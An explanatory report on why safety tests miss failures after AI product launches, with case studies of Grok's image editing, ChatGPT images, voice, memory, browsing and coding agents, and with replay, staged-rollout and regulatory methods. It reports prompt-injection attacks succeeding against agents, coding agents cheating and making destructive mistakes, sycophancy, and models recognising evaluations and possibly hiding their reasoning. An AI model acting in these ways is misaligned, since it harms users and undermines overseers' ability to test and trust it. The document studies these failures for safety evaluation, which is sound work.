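The detectors stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would have succeeded against Fable 5.1, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in nearly half of the scenarios. If each of the 200 attempts per scenario had the same independent 2.05% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 98% of scenarios, so the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. Real attackers rarely get 200 attempts at a known target, so the test is harsher than most real use.

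As in the outside tests of Claude Fable 5, the model named in the results may not be the one that answered. Claude Code hands flagged requests to Opus 4.8, while the API refuses them unless the customer has set up a fallback model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* notes that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers had to search for it. In another prompt injection test, of Fable 5.1, roughly half of the coding runs switched to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded at almost the same rate against both models, but a developer could not assume the same for other kinds of failure.

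The Claude Code misuse test also covers only cybersecurity requests, although a growing share of sessions involves documents and data. Anthropic tests other kinds of misuse, such as surveillance and abusive content, with agents that operate a computer, but not in Claude Code. The gap is larger for accidents. Anthropic looked for reckless actions by Opus 4.8 mainly by running the model in various test set-ups, and its assessment does not cover changes in behaviour caused by Claude Code or other products. An update to Claude Code's permissions or instructions could make destructive mistakes more common without affecting those results.

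## What the cases share and where they differ

The six cases differ in how quickly use changed, what the developer had tested, and how much people outside the company can measure.

| Case | What was new | How fast use moved | What the developer tested | What happened | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images in ChatGPT, 2025 | Lifelike pictures and edits of uploaded photographs | Surge within a day | Filters and refusals on difficult prompts; the "real-world" set was text only | A craze for Studio Ghibli portraits, which the rules allowed | Good on use, poor on harm |
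| Grok's edit button on X, 2025 | One-click access to an older ability | Fourteenfold rise over nine days, mostly after Musk's posts | No published test; staff had warned managers | Between 1.8 and 3 million sexualised images | Good on use and harm, poor on the button's own effect |
| Voice, 2024 and 2026 | Speech as input and output | Unknown | Written prompts read aloud; live sessions with red teamers | Weaker safeguards on some spoken tasks; more emotional conversations | Good on the models, poor on use |
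| Memory and long conversations, 2024–2026 | Notes that carry over between chats | Unknown | No launch test for sycophancy before April 2025 | A flattering GPT-4o; more misplaced agreement when models had notes | Good in experiments, poor in live products |
| Browsing and connected accounts, 2025–2026 | Strangers' text as input; actions on websites | Short-lived peak of four million weekly users | Refusals; attacks planted in web pages | Models attempted harmful tasks they had refused in chat; attacks succeeded in tests | Good in tests, poor on real attacks |
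| Coding agents, 2025–2026 | Many actions from one prompt | Users tripled in a month; autonomy rose gradually | Harmful requests inside the product; accidents mostly outside it | Destructive mistakes, cheating and criminal use | Fair, but mostly companies' own figures |

Only the Grok case has both a well-dated jump in use and an outside count of the harmful results. ChatGPT's image launch produced a clear jump, but nobody outside OpenAI can count the forbidden pictures people made in private chats. For voice and memory, researchers have good evidence of failures, but there is no public data showing that use changed suddenly. The six cases therefore give less support than their number might suggest to the idea that a launch can suddenly change use and make a safety test out of date.

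### Why tests miss failures

A test can include only requests that somebody has thought of. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT's image editing, it had no real user requests to copy. The head of model behaviour at OpenAI wrote that week, in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, that staff were "always humbled after launch, discovering use cases we never imagined", including some that seemed obvious afterwards. With more time, the same testers would probably still have missed many of the same uses.

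Voice added a new kind of input. Speech models often gave children the same answers they gave adults. Typed prompts could not have exposed this failure, because the transcripts of the child's and the adult's requests are identical.

Developers can also add parts to a product after they have tested its model. GPT-4o's refusals in chat, for example, were weak evidence of what it would do once researchers had connected it to a browser.

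Some failures appear only after a system has built up a history. A test with an empty memory could not have revealed how often GPT-5.2 adopted users' mistaken moral views from stored notes. Agents have a similar weakness when a harmful task consists of many steps that each look innocent.

On X, the problem was that many users copied one use they saw in Grok's public replies. Testing Grok with varied requests could have shown how often it undressed people, but not that such images would soon dominate its output. Conger and colleagues compare the result with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material about real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. At its average rate in early January, Grok's account posted that many sexualised images of women in under six hours. The comparison is loose because videos take more work than pictures. Imran Ahmed, who runs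 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, pointed to factors outside the underlying model. He said that no earlier nudifying tool had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform.

Finally, a developer may know the failure rate and still face a very large number of failures, as with OpenAI's classifier that missed 3% of photographs of children. According to OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025), more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in the first week. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred of those images had started from a photograph of a child. At exactly the published miss rate, the classifier would have missed about 210,000 of those seven million photographs.

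Several of these causes can act together. An agent that reads email has a new kind of input, new software around the model, and many steps at which it can go wrong. Finding out which of these causes matters takes separate experiments, such as those in which Kumar and colleagues gave chatbots long web pages and simulated tools.

### Risks the developers knew about

Better measurement would probably not have prevented the Grok scandal, because journalists had documented the behaviour seven months earlier and staff had warned managers about it. Former employees told Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output, to avoid teaching the chatbot to produce it. By the summer of 2025 it had changed that policy. Musk was also promoting "user active seconds", a new measure of success based on how long people spent talking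 to Grok. If these accounts are right, xAI was deliberately becoming more permissive, and a precise failure rate would have measured a risk it had already chosen to take.

xAI could also have copied safeguards from a competitor. X's usual filter for child abuse material recognised only known images, but in March 2025 OpenAI was already checking both uploads and finished pictures with a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn, designed to recognise abuse images that are not in any database. OpenAI also tested its safeguards on erotic content separately. They let through unsafe output in 2.1% of 364 cases from human red teamers and 0.8% of 927 synthetic ones, or about seven or eight failures in each set.

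Vergnolle argues that the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess the risks their services create, should have helped prevent the scandal. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law or better enforcement of existing ones. A duty to assess risks makes little difference unless someone checks that a company has assessed the right risks and has the power to make it act on the results.

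The flattering version of GPT-4o is a less clear case. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but had not turned that work into a launch test. It expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. A sycophancy score could plausibly have changed the decision here, because managers could have weighed it against the encouraging user trial.

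OpenAI's looser rules for images were also a deliberate choice. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* explains that the model used to refuse requests such as making a person in a picture heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive. It argues that developers pay too much attention to hypothetical harms and too little to the jokes, lessons and small pleasures that a ban prevents. The argument is reasonable, and OpenAI kept stricter rules for anything involving children, but no test based on the looser rules would have flagged the Ghibli portraits.

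### Do new kinds of prompts make answers worse?

Seegmiller and Preum's comparison of older and newer prompts was part of a broader test of the general claim that models perform worse when people start using them differently. They took 479,000 opening prompts in English from the public WildChat logs and divided them in three ways: into twelve periods, into eight groups of users based on when they joined and how much they wrote, and into nine places, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

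They then trained three small open models on 27 different selections of prompts and OpenAI's replies, producing 81 models. They compared each with a model trained on prompts from the same period, group or place as the test questions, and GPT-4o judged which gave the better answer. The 192 pairings, each with 100 test prompts and three base models, made 57,600 evaluation prompts. The study's figure of 4.68 million training prompts is almost ten times the number the researchers had, so it appears to include a selection again every time that selection is used in a pairing.

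The table shows the prompts' similarity on MAUVE, a scale that compares the meanings of two collections of text and scores identical ones 1. It also shows how the models performed against their better-matched rivals.

| Difference between training and test prompts | Similarity (MAUVE) | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – | – |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
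| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Two other measures also showed larger differences across time, places and user groups than between random samples. One of them, BLEU, counts shared sequences of words and fell from 0.57 for random samples to 0.24 across time and 0.16 across places. But perplexity, which reflects how poorly a model predicts the new prompts, showed hardly any difference from random samples, and by that measure the user groups were even slightly more alike.

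The study's headline result, a "73% average loss", means that models lost 73% of their comparisons, not that their answers became 73% worse. A model can lose a comparison by a small margin. The effect of time alone was modest. Excluding ties, rivals with newer training data won about 54% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

The losses also don't depend simply on how much the prompts differed. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, but models lost about twice as often across groups. Models trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California lost 77% of comparisons. The similarity between those two sets of prompts was 0.54, the same as the average across periods, where models lost only 44%.

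The study's design may explain much of this. In the comparisons across time, the rival model's training data covered the earlier periods as well as the later one, so the two models had learned from similar material. In the other comparisons, they had learned from different people or places. Heavy users also tended to reuse templates with small changes, so training a rival on their prompts may have exposed it to near copies of the test questions.

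If the difference between user groups is real, it matters for launches that bring in new people, such as the knowledge workers who took up Codex. The newcomers' requests may differ from earlier ones in ways that affect a model, and by more than a year of gradual change among existing users would suggest. But Seegmiller and Preum trained each small model on at most 10,000 prompts, while commercial assistants are trained on a much wider range of material and should handle unfamiliar users better.

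The study provides almost no evidence about safety. The researchers started from a version of WildChat without toxic conversations, which removed many of the prompts a safety test would need. They used only the first message of each conversation, so they could not observe failures that build up over a conversation. They instructed GPT-4o to prefer the answer that better followed the user's request, so a model that complied with a harmful request could have beaten one that refused. The study also does not compare use before and after a feature launch. But in one of the later prompts, a user asked for help writing instructions for Midjourney, another company's image generator, which suggests that such products can change what people ask a chatbot for.

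### What old tests can still predict

Williams and colleagues used the same public collection to study failures directly. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then used the rates of forbidden or deceptive replies to forecast the rates in ChatGPT. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent ChatGPT conversations. Using conversations that were about two years old and held with much weaker models therefore made the average error only about 40% larger. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

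In ordinary chat, old prompts lose some of their value but remain useful. Failure rates also persist from one model to the next. Of the 20 kinds of failure the team tracked, nine changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A forecast of no change was hard to beat. Across the GPT-5 launches they studied, from August 2025 to March 2026, the researchers knew of only one significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, the disguised use of the browser as a calculator.

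The difficult prompts that OpenAI uses in its system cards predicted live use less well. When the rate of a failure in live use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, changes in the test scores correctly predicted the direction only 54% of the time. The good forecasts came from ordinary conversations, so they don't show that conventional safety tests predict much about live use.

These results also cover a narrow part of what people do with AI. The researchers left out business accounts, ChatGPT's Codex traffic and conversations with file attachments, and they studied launches of new models rather than new features. They tested coding agents separately, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work, mainly to see whether a simulation could imitate the tools realistically.

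Test results have held for new features in some cases, so it would be wrong to discard a chat test whenever a product changes. But while GPT-4o still refused requests in speech that it had refused in chat, it largely stopped refusing them in a browser, and no one could have predicted either outcome from its chat results alone.

Developers also foresaw more of these problems than later headlines suggest. OpenAI tested for voice imitation and speaker identification before it launched voice, though it judged that voice did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In its March 2025 image report, OpenAI warned that the tool could alter photographs in ways that hurt the people in them, nine months before Grok did this on a huge scale. Turning a warning into a test was harder and took OpenAI more than a year for both emotional reliance and weapons diagrams.

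### Launches that caused little trouble

These six cases cannot show how often launches go wrong, because journalists and researchers pay more attention to the ones that do. Suppose five of every 100 launches cause serious harm. If four of those five get detailed coverage, along with four of the other 95, half of the launches covered in detail will have caused serious harm, compared with 5% of all launches.

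OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o give a rough idea of what a complete list might look like. In the year to early May 2025, the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. If the flattering version was one of them, and the other four caused no similar trouble, one in five went badly wrong. With so few updates, the 95% range for the underlying rate runs from below 1% to about 72%, so even a complete list this short is of little use for estimating that rate.

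Publicity also depends on where a failure happens. Grok replied in public, so outsiders could collect thousands of its pictures. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in a private conversation may leave no trace that researchers can find. The published cases therefore over-represent harmful launches in general but probably under-represent harm in private conversations.

The launch of ChatGPT Images 2.0 appears to have changed use without a known rise in harm. OpenAI announced on 1 May 2026 that image use had grown by more than half in a few weeks, in a post reproduced in LatestLY's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Usage Surges 50%* (2026). The Free Press Journal reports that people in India alone made more than a billion images in less than a month. Neither article mentions an increase in harmful images, but the public figures could not show one, because even OpenAI's later safety report on ChatGPT Images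 2.5 covers only adversarial prompts.

The original image launch in March 2025 is a more revealing comparison with Grok. In its first week, ChatGPT made about 100 million images a day, roughly 200 times the daily rate at which Grok's account posted images during the January surge. If only about 0.26% of ChatGPT's images that week had been sexualised images of women, they would have matched the 1.8 million that The New York Times counted from Grok. Some may have existed in private chats, but the best-known complaint about the launch was that ChatGPT imitated a drawing style.

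A sudden change in use was therefore not enough to cause a scandal like Grok's. ChatGPT had stricter safeguards than Grok, and its users decided whether to post the pictures it made, whereas Grok posted its pictures itself.

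## Testing a feature before and during its launch

A developer preparing a launch has to test the whole product as well as the model, because filters, buttons and automatic posting are outside the model. The developer can then replay old conversations through the new system, forecast new uses, release the feature to a few people first, and check the first days of real traffic.

### Testing the whole product

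In a product test, testers send requests through the finished app, or a close copy of it, with its standing instructions, filters, tools and stored notes in place. They grade whatever reaches the user, including any action the system takes. If the developer also records what each safeguard blocked, as OpenAI did in its 2026 image tests, the results show which safeguards block the most.

Testers can isolate a feature's effect by sending every request both with the feature on and with it off, as researchers did with stored notes. A model's replies to the same request can vary, so each version needs several runs.

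The number of versions to test grows quickly. In January 2026, people could reach Grok's image tools by tagging its account, clicking the edit button, opening the Grok tab inside X or using the separate app. If the rules also differ between free and paying users, and between countries with and without a legal ban, those four routes become 16 configurations. A budget of 3,000 tests then allows about 190 for each, and 190 tests without a failure put an upper limit of about 1.6% on a configuration's failure rate. Running all 3,000 on one configuration could lower that limit to 0.1% but miss failures in the others. For example, X's first fix blocked tagged requests but left the edit button open to free users.

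A product test can't include uses that no tester thought of, and its results go out of date whenever the developer rewrites the standing instructions or adjusts a filter. The prompts may also look artificial to the model, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell real conversations from tests. It labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with about 99% or more of the transcripts from each of six groups of conventional tests. GPT-5.2 also sometimes raised the possibility without being asked. In tests designed to tempt it into scheming, its reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

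### Replaying old conversations

Real conversations avoid much of this problem. OpenAI researchers described an early version of their replay method in 2025 and published a full account, under the name deployment simulation, in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations. They keep everything up to each message and delete what followed.
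2. The new model writes the next reply, in a set-up as close to the live product as possible.
3. An automatic auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, they apply the same grading to live conversations and compare the result with the forecast.

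The last step makes the method unusually easy to check. For GPT-5.4, the team recorded its hypotheses in advance and fixed its forecasts before looking at the live results, although it had updated its software after the model's release. OpenAI reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

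Replay was most useful when live rates had changed. Among forbidden-content categories whose live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 out of 13, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 tracked categories changed by that much, and replay was more accurate than a forecast of no change in eight of those 11. Across all 20 categories, it had no clear advantage over the no-change forecast.

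Those changes came from new models, however. A new feature creates a problem that a larger sample can't solve, because old conversations don't contain requests that nobody could make before. A developer that replayed ChatGPT's February 2025 traffic through the new image tool would have found people asking for pictures, but probably very few asking it to redraw a family photograph as a Ghibli scene. Williams and colleagues' sample would have helped even less, because it left out all conversations with file attachments.

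In the formula for adding a new use to the old ones, replay can still estimate p, the changed product's failure rate on old uses. For example, replay with realistic notes could reveal whether a new memory system makes ordinary medical advice worse. The developer has to estimate q, the failure rate on the new use, another way.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on the outside world. If an unreleased agent replayed a request to tidy a server, it could delete real files. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' outputs. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to online services. A third program, built on GPT-5.4, then tried to pick out the real session from each pair of real and simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of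 the time when the second model had none of the extra resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

That result is encouraging, but the simulator also ran on GPT-5.4, so the two programs may have had some of the same weaknesses. The sessions came from OpenAI employees. The database would also contain few or no past calls to a newly launched tool, and the original conversation is less useful when the agent departs from it. Simulation is therefore probably least realistic for the newest features.

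Outsiders can run a weaker version with public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used chatbot logs from WildChat to forecast misbehaviour in real use. The forecasting errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the others. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. These conversations are of little use to an outside tester when a product gains a browser or a command line.

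Replaying old conversations can miss rare failures, even in ordinary chat. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the riskier conversations and then correcting the rates for the skewed sample, but that works only if the old conversations contain something that triggers the failure.

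### Forecasting new uses

Replay can't supply the new requests, so developers have to guess them. They can start by listing what people might do with the feature and estimating a rough share of requests for each use. Competitors' products, press reports, complaints and users' workarounds for the missing feature can all suggest uses to list. The press had first reported the most important use to list for Grok's edit button seven months before the button launched. The most important use of ChatGPT's image tool would have been harder to predict.

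The forecast then helps the developer divide up its tests. Suppose the developer can run 3,000 tests and expects three kinds of request, with shares w₁, w₂ and w₃. If it runs nᵢ tests of kind i and they all pass, the 3/n rule gives a ceiling on the overall failure rate of 3w₁/n₁ + 3w₂/n₂ + 3w₃/n₃. This ceiling is lowest when each nᵢ is proportional to the square root of wᵢ.

| Kind of request | Forecast share | Tests | Ceiling on its failure rate |
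|---|---|---|---|
| Old uses | 90% | 2,110 | 0.14% |
| Expected new use | 9% | 667 | 0.45% |
| Unlikely new use | 1% | 223 | 1.3% |

With this division, the ceiling on the overall rate is 0.18%. Dividing the tests in proportion to the shares, or testing each kind 1,000 times, would give a ceiling of 0.3%.

The larger benefit comes when the forecast is wrong. Suppose the unlikely use suddenly grows to 40% of requests, while the other two shrink in proportion. The ceiling on the overall rate rises to about 0.64%. If the developer had divided its tests in proportion to the forecast shares, it would have run only 30 tests of the unlikely use, and the ceiling would be about 4%. It takes little effort to run a couple of hundred tests to guard against this, even if the use never becomes common.

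Some failures are also much worse than others. A developer can allow for this by multiplying each share by the severity of a failure before taking the square root. If a failure in the unlikely use would do 25 times as much harm as one elsewhere, the ratio of that use's tests to those for other uses should rise fivefold.

None of this helps with a use that is missing from the list. Such a use has no tests, so its ceiling stays at 100%, and the only way to discover the use is to let people try the feature.

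### Releasing to a few people first

In a staged rollout, the developer gives a feature to a small group and widens access in steps. This tests the feature on real requests while limiting the number of people affected by any failure.

Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in a preview of N conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N, which is 63% for 100,000 conversations and 95% for 300,000. If the finished feature will handle a million conversations a day and the preview includes 1% of users, the preview collects 10,000 conversations a day. It therefore needs ten days to have a 63% chance of seeing the failure and thirty days to have a 95% chance.

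Those percentages apply only if somebody recognises the failure and preview users behave like later ones. The table shows how the chance falls when neither is true.

| Conversations in the preview | Every failure recognised | One in ten recognised | One in ten recognised, and preview users trigger it a tenth as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1 million | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
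| 3 million | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

Recognition failed in OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o, and a larger trial would only have produced more approving ratings.

Preview users also tend to differ from later users. Early users, such as the top-paying subscribers who got Comet's agent first, often know more about technology and may use a new feature more carefully or test its limits more. Novelty also affects what people ask for, since Comet's users at first made a different mix of requests than they did later.

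A developer can reduce the first problem by choosing preview users at random from all its customers. This also creates a comparison group. If 1% of users have a new image tool and the other 99% do not, the developer can compare the two groups' requests to see how the tool changes use, without confusing its effect with the effects of other launches in the same month.

Even a random preview contains fewer independent tests than conversations. If only one user in 10,000 ever triggers a certain failure, but does so twice in 20 conversations, the overall rate is still one in 100,000 conversations. A preview with 5,000 users and 100,000 conversations would have only a 39% chance of including such a user. If the failures occurred independently across conversations, the preview would have a 63% chance of including at least one failure. Misuse is often concentrated among a few users. In the later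 study of Grok, nine people accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases.

Some behaviour appears only when a feature is widely used. The surge on X owed much to Musk's audience and to Grok's public replies, and a private preview would have had neither. Criminals also have little reason to plant attacks in web pages for an agent that few people use. A private preview is therefore better evidence about honest mistakes in ordinary use than about crazes or attacks.

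### Checking the first days of use

Once everyone has the feature, the developer can grade a sample of live conversations. The developer can then replace the forecast share of each type of use with the share seen in the sample, and check whether failure rates match the predictions. This is also the first method that can detect a craze for one type of use.

A purely random sample is a poor way to test a new feature that few people use. If the feature accounts for 1% of traffic, a random sample of 10,000 conversations will contain only about 100 that used it. The developer could instead sample 5,000 conversations that used the feature, 50 times as many, and 5,000 that didn't. To estimate the overall failure rate, it would multiply the first group's rate by 0.01 and the second's by 0.99, then add the results.

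Frequent failures show up quickly. With 5,000 conversations a day from the feature, a failure rate of 1% would produce about 50 failures on the first day. A rate of one in 100,000 would produce one every 20 days on average, and the developer would need user complaints or an automatic search of all conversations to find it sooner. Speed matters when use shifts suddenly. The Ghibli craze took about a day to develop, so a monthly report would have described it after its peak.

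Ordinary fluctuations can look like the effect of a launch. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model replaced it. Changes to the standing instructions and other adjustments after release caused some of that variation. A developer therefore needs several weeks of earlier data before it can attribute one day's rise in misbehaviour to a new feature.

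The grading also depends on what the grader looks for. A fixed list of failures makes results comparable over time, but the list may not cover a new kind of harm, so OpenAI's method adds an open-ended search. That search would have found the disguised use of the browser as a calculator before GPT-5.1's release. This is promising, but it is a single example of a fairly common failure. Some graders also rely on reading the model's reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less clearly or learn to hide their intentions.

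Privacy rules exclude other conversations from live sampling. OpenAI's study left out Temporary Chats and users who had not allowed it to use their conversations to improve its models. People with something to hide may be more likely to choose those settings. Live sampling also detects a failure only after someone has experienced it.

### The legal duty to assess a new function

Most of these tests are voluntary, but some laws require an assessment before a launch. Under Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), very large online platforms and search engines must assess the serious risks their services create in the European Union. They must do so at least once a year and "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

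The provision refers to functions and does not mention models, so a new button on an unchanged model can require an assessment. It covers risks from how people use a service as well as from its design, and the interests at stake include human dignity, private life, data protection and the rights of the child. The assessment must consider how severe and how probable each risk is. A forecast of new uses would fit naturally into it.

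The phrase "critical impact" weakens the duty because Article 34 gives no number for it and the platform makes the first judgement itself. A company that doesn't expect trouble can conclude that no assessment is due, even though an assessment is the best way to find out whether trouble is likely. The duty also applies only to platforms and search engines above a certain size, so a small company could release the same image editor without triggering it.

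On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened a formal case about this duty. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two main questions about Grok. The first is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok's functions into its network, including the spread of illegal content and harm from gender-based violence. The second is whether X carried out a special risk assessment before deploying functions with a critical impact, and sent the report to the Commission. The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised".

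It may matter which launch the Commission examines. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) reports that X had deployed Grok in various ways since 2024, including for text, images and background information on posts. The Commission's announcement refers to Grok's functions in general, without singling out the edit button. If each important function needs its own assessment, an earlier review of Grok as a chatbot would not have covered the button.

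Vergnolle, who found no assessment of Grok in X's three annual reports, also examined whether X could legitimately leave it out. She concludes from the companies' legal and technical ties that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's service or a related system, which the law also covers. She adds that in the reports X addressed the protection of minors mainly through age checks and controls on their access to the platform. That approach would overlook a child who never uses X but whose photograph someone else posts there.

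This is strong evidence of a gap in the annual reports, but the special assessment before a launch is a separate document, so it may exist despite that gap. The Commission has not decided whether Vergnolle's reading of the law is right. PPC Land notes that opening a case does not prejudge its outcome, and Vergnolle still described this one as undecided on 3 December 2026.

A decision could take much longer. On the same day, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced provisional findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. That case had begun in April 2024, and at the same pace the first findings on Grok would arrive in the second half of 2028. The Meta case shows that the Commission will challenge the content of a risk assessment as well as the lack of one. It objected that Meta had not sufficiently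 examined the tactics scammers repeatedly used, such as AI-generated videos or pictures of public figures. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

X's most recent public defence came in November 2026, after Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, quotes a statement that users had deliberately broken the rules and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that the company had "acted promptly" to tighten protections. The statement covers what users did and how the company responded, but not what X had assessed before the launch, which is the subject of Article 34. Many successful requests were too plainly worded to count as circumvention.

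### Britain, Canada and the new EU ban

British law appears to set a lower threshold. According to the law firm Katten, the Online Safety Act requires a service to update its assessment of illegal content before making any significant change. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that by 14 October the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child abuse material, but had reached no findings on those duties. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

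A completed investigation by Canada's privacy commissioner shows how an assessment of an earlier version can fail to cover a new feature. Pixel Envy's *No Privacy Impact Assessment Was Conducted of Grok Imagine Until After Launch* reports that the companies had completed a privacy assessment of the previous version of Grok's image tool. The new version, Grok Imagine, launched in July 2025. Mondaq reports that the companies did not complete its assessment until March 2026, about two months after the surge on X, and that even then it did not accurately reflect the risks.

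In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that X and xAI had broken the country's privacy law for businesses. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) reports that he recommended warning people about the risks before they post and suspending the Grok function until X had comprehensive privacy safeguards. The companies rejected the findings, arguing that they had removed illegal content and limited what users could do. The commissioner cannot force them to comply.

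Companies' own rules can require new tests under different conditions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which concerns severe harms such as weapons, triggered no new evaluations for the March 2025 image launch. So a feature can need a legal assessment of privacy or child safety without triggering a company's procedure for catastrophic risks. A developer that relies only on that procedure to test a launch could miss most of the harms in the Grok case.

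Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has also prohibited systems that create child abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Providers of image tools must build in safeguards against both. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

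The ban avoids the argument over what counts as a critical impact, because the outputs are illegal whether they come from a new feature or an old one. It also gives companies a reason to retest after small changes, since a minor adjustment to a filter could put them in breach. The duty to assess risks is vaguer and slower to enforce, but it can cover harms that nobody has seen yet, while a list of banned outputs can include only those lawmakers already know about.

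### Delay against late discovery

Every extra week of testing keeps a useful feature from people who want it. How much safety the delay adds depends on how common the failure is and how quickly the developer can respond.

In the earlier example of a feature with a million conversations a day, suppose the developer needs five days to fix a failure after noticing it. If the failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a full launch causes about 50 failures during those five days, while a preview with 1% of users causes half a failure on average. But the preview must run for 30 days to have a 95% chance of showing the problem, and in that time the other 99% of users miss about 30 million conversations with the feature. The developer therefore delays about 600,000 conversations for each failure it prevents, and far more on average if most features have no such flaw.

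If the failure instead occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a full launch causes 5,000 failures in five days, and the preview causes about 50. One day of preview would almost certainly reveal the problem, because it would produce ten failures on average. The developer would delay only about 200 conversations for each failure it prevents.

A short preview is therefore worth running to catch common failures, but a long one is hard to justify for rare failures unless they do serious or permanent damage. The worst failures on X were common, and they were hard to undo because copies of a picture can survive after the original post disappears.

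A preview is more valuable when a company is slow to fix problems. OpenAI finished rolling back its April 2025 update about five days after the update began. X announced its block on editing real people into revealing clothes two weeks after Musk's posts on 31 December. If the fix takes 14 days instead of five, the full launch in the example causes 14,000 common failures instead of 5,000, which makes a one-day preview almost three times as valuable.

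Repeated testing takes work, though some methods now require less of it. OpenAI says the software for replay has to be built only once, and the developer can then reuse the conversations and graders and increase coverage by using more computing power. Product tests with new prompts still need people to write the prompts, check the grading and decide what the product should allow. Running every test after every small change would take staff away from studying new uses. A developer could replay old conversations after each update and run the new-prompt tests only when a change adds a new kind of input, a new action or a much larger audience.

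Developers can also delay the riskiest part of a feature and launch the rest, as OpenAI did in March 2025 when it held back edits to realistic photographs of children. X could have limited the edit button to pictures users posted themselves while it tested edits to other people's pictures. Some people would have reposted a stranger's photograph to get around the limit, but that takes more effort than clicking a button under the original.
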